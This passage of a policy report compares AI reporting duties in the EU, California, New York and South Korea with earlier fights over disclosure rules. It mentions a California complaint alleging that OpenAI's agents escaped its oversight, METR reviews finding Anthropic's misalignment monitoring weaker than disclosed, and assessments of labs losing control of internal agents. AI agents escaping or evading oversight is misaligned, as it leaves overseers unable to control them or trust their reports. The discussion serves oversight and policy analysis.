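Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can still designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that it doesn't belong in that category. The state laws have no similar provision. California's legislature knew about this gap, because SB 53 mentions the risk from smaller systems and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, recommends that future laws consider more than computing power.

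Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. Each year more developers can afford 10^25 operations, and some of their models will be far behind the best. A regulator can therefore have good reasons to raise the threshold and to lower it at the same time.

### Who can move the thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (systemic risk) | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
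| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for most duties | The legislature, which gets yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The legislature; the new office can write rules, but the numbers are in the statute |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | The government, by amending its decree |

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 to match the American threshold, only two of the 25 models that have a numerical estimate on Epoch's list would remain above it.

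### South Korea's decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. It requires safety measures for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and left that amount to be set by presidential decree. The science ministry reported a draft of the decree on 8 September 2025 under the motto "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

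The decree calls systems trained with at least 10^26 operations "high-performance" AI, a term that the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as new and confusing. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life and submit the results. Baker Botts, a law firm, found that a draft notice published with the decree added risk-based criteria to the computing test, so a model above 10^26 is not automatically covered.

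According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry said at the drafting stage that no Korean or foreign model met the standard but that it expected some to do so soon. If Epoch is right, Grok-3 had passed the computing threshold several months earlier. The ministry may have been counting only models that also met the other criteria, or it may not have had the figures. Outside evidence suggests that the decree's computing threshold covers Grok-3, perhaps Claude Opus 4, and any larger models released since. Epoch's list includes no Korean company even at 10^25, so for now the duty seems to fall on foreign developers.

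An article for IAPP argues that a threshold ten times the EU's ensures that very few models will ever qualify. It adds that the ministry could have extended the Act's list of high-risk uses but chose not to. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, objects to all computing thresholds as blunt and recommends that officials judge how systems perform instead.

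Parliament left the number for the government to set, so the decree did not weaken the Act. But that number determined how many developers would have to report, and the government chose one that, by its own account, covered none.

### What developers publish

In 2023, before any of these laws applied, Stanford researchers and their colleagues began tracking what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of their index, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from AI agents.

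| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Companies' reports for seven, public information for six; revised indicators |

The rise and the fall are both partly due to changes in method. In 2024, companies could make information public by including it in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies.

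Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computing and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Companies evidently can disclose if they want to, since IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

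Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. Of these four subjects, the EU's public training summary covers only training data.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code works, because transparent companies may be more willing to sign. Mistral signed and still finished in the bottom group. The index came out four months after the EU duties began, before anyone could enforce them and before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly measures voluntary practice.

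No comparable study seems to have scored the frameworks that SB 53 requires or the training summaries. The best evidence on the summaries is that the AI Office had to write to companies that had not published one.

Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has added a separate "frontier compliance framework". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new document as weaker, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In a reply reproduced in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

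Both can be right, because the threat of fines gives a developer a reason to write a loose framework in California as well as in New York. If other companies do the same, they could promise less in the frameworks the law requires than they did in their earlier voluntary policies.

### Alleged breaches

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The first page of the lawsuit that followed in November does not cite SB 53.

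In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges, among other claims, that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has the same problem.

Neither California nor the European Commission is known to have penalised a company for breaking an AI reporting duty. South Korea has promised companies a period of guidance before it issues any fines.

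### What the redactions hide

SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. Readers can't tell whether the missing passages would change a document's conclusion. Anthropic has let the evaluation group METR read some of its unredacted material, so METR can compare the two versions.

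In its August 2026 risk report, which it publishes under its own policy, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

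Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither. It was stricter in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It let METR list the important evidence that METR could not discuss.

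One comparison between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report has been published. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public sentence sounds much more certain than the private text, though it is not false. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison in November, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the firmer wording in August.

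The difference matters because the report is supposed to track the danger of this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the general case for redacting safety information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators access close to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra thinks safety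 standards can't develop if everyone else has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

Cotra's objection is strongest where evaluators are unsure. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't propose a better interpretation without seeing that evidence.

### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic's August report also covers a system it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that only Anthropic's staff use it. SB 53 covers developers as soon as they start training a model above the threshold, but requires them to publish a report on the model only when they release it. The EU's duties likewise cover only models on the market.

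California's summaries of internal risks are confidential, so the public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to write about it. A company that discloses less could run a more capable model for a year without publishing anything about it, even if the model did much of the company's research.

METR has tried to fill the gap with a voluntary assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that they might lose control of AI agents inside their companies. The assessment covered one month.

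## What has stopped or reversed the weakening of a reporting duty?

Most of the cuts described so far still stand, but a few have been partly or wholly reversed. Congress restored the detailed toxic release forms in 2009, the FDA made its hidden device reports public in 2019, and the EU has created a public label for data centres. Legislators can also protect a duty in advance, but every safeguard that makes it harder to weaken also makes it harder to correct.

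### Automatic defaults

An agency can leave a reporting duty without effect by never finishing its rule, as CISA has done with cyber incident reports. A "hammer" clause prevents this by putting a rule into effect if the agency misses its deadline.

In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, the U.S. Congress gave the FDA 24 months, until 8 November 1992, to write rules for labels on most packaged foods. If the FDA missed the deadline, its proposed rules would count as final.

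The FDA published its main proposals in November 1991 and then reviewed more than 40,000 comments. Late in the process it clashed with the Agriculture Department, which regulates meat and had promised to adopt matching labels. The FDA wanted labels to show each nutrient as a percentage of a person's daily needs, and department officials complained that this would confuse people. A senator who had helped write the law blamed the meat industry, which denied it.

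The Bush administration did not reach a compromise by the deadline. The year-old proposals took effect without refinements that health officials and the food industry had recommended, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled*. President Bush then called in the two secretaries, according to the newspaper's *Bush to Seek to End Feud Over Food Labeling Rules*, and the health department announced an agreement on 2 December in *Labeling for Processed Foods* (HHS, 1992). The FDA published the negotiated rules on 6 January 1993, 59 days after the deadline, and revoked the default ones the same day.

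The FDA wrote in its notice of revocation, *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), that the hammer clause had "fully achieved its important purpose". The agency was judging its own work, but *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) also found that the clause pushed officials to settle key issues. It strengthened the FDA's position against both the food companies and the rest of the executive branch. This is only one case, however, and the FDA had been working on new labels since 1989, before Congress acted. Congress used the device again in a 1992 act on dietary supplements. About two weeks before the 1992 act's deadline, an FDA official said the agency "fully intends" to meet it, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

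A hammer provision makes a proposed rule final if the agency misses its deadline, so it favours whoever writes the proposal. Because the FDA wanted informative labels, the default it proposed was demanding. An agency that wanted little reporting could propose a weak rule and let it take effect by missing the deadline.

A proposed rule that takes effect by default can also be a poor one. The FDA thought it unfair to industry and consumers to keep the unrefined version, and feared that manufacturers would have to relabel their products twice. If the 2022 cyber incident law had contained such a default, CISA's proposal would have become final in October 2025, and some 316,000 organisations would now have to report under definitions that the government itself wants to narrow.

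### Details written into the statute

An agency cannot change what legislators have fixed in statute. The Clean Air Act excludes emission data from its confidentiality protections, which kept the figures for each American power plant public. By contrast, the European Commission could make the figures for each data centre confidential with one paragraph of a delegated act.

This protection is strong against officials but does little to stop the legislature from weakening a duty. The EU's methane regulation, whose requirements for energy companies include measuring and reporting their emissions, sets its main dates in the law. In June 2026 the United States, Algeria, Qatar and Nigeria were pressing EU leaders to abandon it (Agence Europe, 2026). Parliament backed a delay in October (Euronews, *MEPs side with industry in vote to delay methane rules*, 2026). On 26 November it voted 341 to 224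 to approve an agreement with the Council postponing several obligations for producers and importers (Votemap, *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*). Opponents of the delay lost, but they knew about it beforehand and could see who voted for it.

Inflation also changes the effect of fixed dollar amounts, widening a law's coverage while reducing the real value of its fines. If prices rise by 3% a year, after ten years a $500 million revenue threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money, so it will cover smaller companies than legislators intended. A maximum fine of $1 million will be worth about $744,000. A fixed definition can also be wrong from the start. For example, SB 53's list of incidents did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

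Legislators can let an agency adjust a reporting threshold within a limit, but someone has to enforce that limit. The 1986 toxic release law set one for each chemical, yet the EPA defended its change to the short form by citing a national total.

### Suits over missed deadlines

Congress more often sets a deadline with no automatic consequence for missing it, so someone has to sue to enforce it. Even without a deadline, US law requires agencies to act within a reasonable time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. When an agency has missed a statutory deadline, courts generally order it to act promptly, which in practice means the plaintiff gets a new deadline. Some judges think they must issue such an order, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of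 Unreasonable Delay*.

GAO's *Environmental Litigation* identified seven key environmental laws that let citizens bring deadline suits. Of the 32 major rules that the EPA said it issued between May 2008 and June 2013, nine followed settlements of such suits, all under the Clean Air Act. GAO found that none of the settlements determined what a rule would contain.

Business groups think these suits have more influence than GAO concluded. Kovacs (2015) disputed GAO's conclusion on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Examining the Federal Regulatory System to Improve Accountability, Transparency and Integrity*. Critics call the practice "sue and settle" and suspect agencies of welcoming suits that let them regulate. The concern about priorities is reasonable, since an agency under a court schedule for one rule will put it ahead of others that may matter more.

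Deadlines do little without such suits. In *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes much regulation, counted 200 rules under three Clean Air Act programmes since 1993. The EPA issued 196 of them late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years.

Europe has a similar remedy. An EU law required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, 21 months after the ruling.

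A lawsuit can force an agency to adopt a reporting rule, but it cannot protect the rule afterwards. Oxfam's lawsuit forced the SEC to adopt its second rule on oil and mining payments, and Congress cancelled that rule less than eight months later.

### Requests for documents

Laws on access to documents help because they can reveal how officials weakened a duty and can sometimes make the reports themselves public.

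After an EU court ruled in favour of broad access to lawmaking documents, the European Parliament received more requests for papers from its negotiations with the Council and the Commission. It granted all of these requests in the five years to July 2024, according to its *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

Company data are harder to get, and the leading cases go both ways. In 2019 four members of the European Parliament won a case at the EU's General Court against the EU's food safety agency, which had refused to give them unpublished studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. The court held that the studies concerned emissions into the environment, so commercial interests could not justify secrecy. In the same year the US Supreme Court ruled against a South Dakota newspaper that wanted to know how much each shop earned from food stamps. The ruling lets the government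 withhold business information that the owner keeps private and that officials have promised to protect. An agency can therefore make company data easier to withhold by promising the companies secrecy.

The newspaper first asked for the data in 2011, eight years before it lost the case. Broad access may also lead companies to write less in reports that a competitor could request.

### The power to object to a delegated act

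Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act before it takes effect, but they rarely do. Between late 2009, when the power began, and mid-2024, Parliament received 1,713 delegated acts and objected to 16, less than 1%. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, counted only two objections by the Council up to 2016.

Kaeding and Stack give two explanations. Members have little time to understand a technical text and win over a committee and then the full house, and they have other business to deal with. The Commission also dislikes open conflict with Parliament, so it tends to accommodate members before a vote. If so, the power has more effect than the count suggests, but through private talks that nobody can measure. Kaeding and Stack also ask whether such bargaining helps interest groups win concessions.

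The voting rule also makes objections harder to pass, because every absence or abstention counts against them. In November 2025 members voted by 359 to 188 to object to new labelling rules for food from Western Sahara, but the objection failed because it needed 360 votes, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject European Commission proposal* reports.

One objection by the European Parliament did defend a disclosure duty. EU law requires the word "nano" on food labels beside ingredients made of extremely small particles. In 2024 the Commission adopted a definition that covered an ingredient only if at least half its particles were that small, although the EU's food safety agency had recommended considering a lower limit, such as 10%. Under the Commission's definition, an ingredient with 30% would not have needed the label. Parliament objected in April 2024 because it found no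 sound scientific argument for the 50% limit, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

Members can use the same power to cut a duty. In October 2023, 44 of them tried to block the sustainability reporting standards as too burdensome, but lost the vote 261 to 359 (Agence Europe, 2023). Their resolution asked for fewer standards, later start dates and higher thresholds, according to Linklaters' *Attempt by European Parliament to block first set of ESRS fails*. The omnibus introduced much of this less than three years later.

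An objection also blocks the whole act, because neither institution can strike out a single paragraph. To stop the secrecy clause for data centres in 2024, members would have had to reject the rules for the entire database six months before the first reports were due.

Congress lost a comparable power in 1983. Until then, hundreds of statutes had let one or both chambers, or even a committee, cancel an executive decision. The Supreme Court ruled that such a vote changes people's legal rights and so must pass both chambers and go to the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains. Resolutions under the Congressional Review Act follow that route. They work well against a previous president's rules, as the oil and mining case showed, but presidents have little reason to sign resolutions against their own administration's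 rules. The attempt to undo the latest PFAS delay would have faced that obstacle even if it had passed the Senate.

### Readers, auditors and other governments

Organised users of the data can notice when a reporting duty is being weakened and argue against it. The Natural Resource Governance Institute did so when it tested the SEC's proposed payment thresholds on European and Canadian reports, and the SEC then lowered them. Fung and colleagues found a similar pattern across US disclosure policies, though public interest in a subject could explain both why its users were organised and why the duty was stronger.

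Users also need to have seen reports before they can defend them. People had been reading the toxic release inventory for two decades when the EPA cut it back, but no member of the public had ever seen a report filed under the Corporate Transparency Act. Organised readers may also defend a figure that costs companies more to report than it is worth to anyone else.

**Outside audits** do more to keep reports accurate than to keep the reporting duty in place. European companies had auditors for their sustainability statements, but legislators still exempted most of the companies. The audits may even have helped the case for cutting, since legislators blamed them for some of the reports' length. They also add costs. There is better evidence for checks by the regulator itself, such as those ECHA began after years of accepting thin chemical files.

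**Publication by default** lets people see when reporting is lost. The FDA's hidden device summaries lasted about twenty years but ended three months after journalists revealed their scale. Publication does not guarantee that a duty survives, since the EPA has proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most sources even though anyone can read the reports. Another drawback is that competitors and attackers can read them too.

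**The same duty in another jurisdiction** keeps some information available when one government cuts back. It also provides evidence, as when European reports on oil and mining payments undermined the prediction that companies would lose contracts, although the SEC still adopted a less detailed rule. Companies ask for a single standard because they otherwise have to meet several sets of requirements. The 1990 food label law, which has the best-known hammer provision, gave them one. The National Academies recount that it overrode state and local label requirements that overlapped with the federal rules, which removed those requirements as a back-up.

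### Which devices the AI laws contain

The devices differ in how much effort they demand from someone outside the government. The table sets this beside what the AI laws provide.

| Device | Who has to act for it to work | EU AI Act | US state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic default | Nobody | None; the Commission may write common rules if a code is inadequate | None for missing rules |
| Details in the statute | Nobody, until legislators reopen the law | Start dates; computing threshold, which the Commission can move | Thresholds, incident definitions and reporting deadlines |
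| Deadline suit | A group or government with money for lawyers | Possible where the Act gives the Commission a date | New York sets no date for its new office's rules |
| Access request | Anyone, perhaps with a lawyer | No right to model documentation or incident reports | Incident reports exempt in California and New York |
| Objection | A majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council | Delegated acts only | None comparable to the EU's |
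| Organised users | Groups that read the reports | Firms that build on models; authors and publishers | Researchers and safety groups, for the published documents |
| Outside audit | Qualified auditors | Outside evaluators under the code, with two exceptions | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Publication by default | Readers | Training summary | Frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
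| Same duty elsewhere | Another legislature | Partly, in the state laws | Other states and the EU |

In the EU, the power to object does not cover most of the texts that set the details for general-purpose models. Parliament could block a higher computing threshold, but it has no vote on the code of practice, the guidelines or the template for training summaries. On implementing acts, it can only state its opinion. Between 2019 and 2024 it adopted 50 non-binding resolutions in which it accused the Commission of exceeding its powers in such acts.

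EU legislators have added deadlines for the Commission more readily than any other safeguard. In June 2026 the Commission expressed concern about deadlines it faced in the follow-up to the AI omnibus. If the Commission misses a deadline, a member state or Parliament has grounds to sue, as Sweden did, but nothing takes effect automatically.

Among the state laws, New York's condition for accepting federal incident reports in place of its own comes closest to an automatic safeguard against a weakened duty. If the federal duty became too weak, companies would again have to report to New York without a new vote by the legislature. The clause has not yet been used, and the office would first have to decide that the federal duty had fallen short.

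Incident reporting is the AI duty least protected against weakening. State statutes fix the definitions, but the public cannot obtain the reports by request, and no group outside government reads enough of them to notice a change. If New York's office accepted less detailed reports from 2027, the public could find out only from the yearly anonymised totals, which start in 2028.
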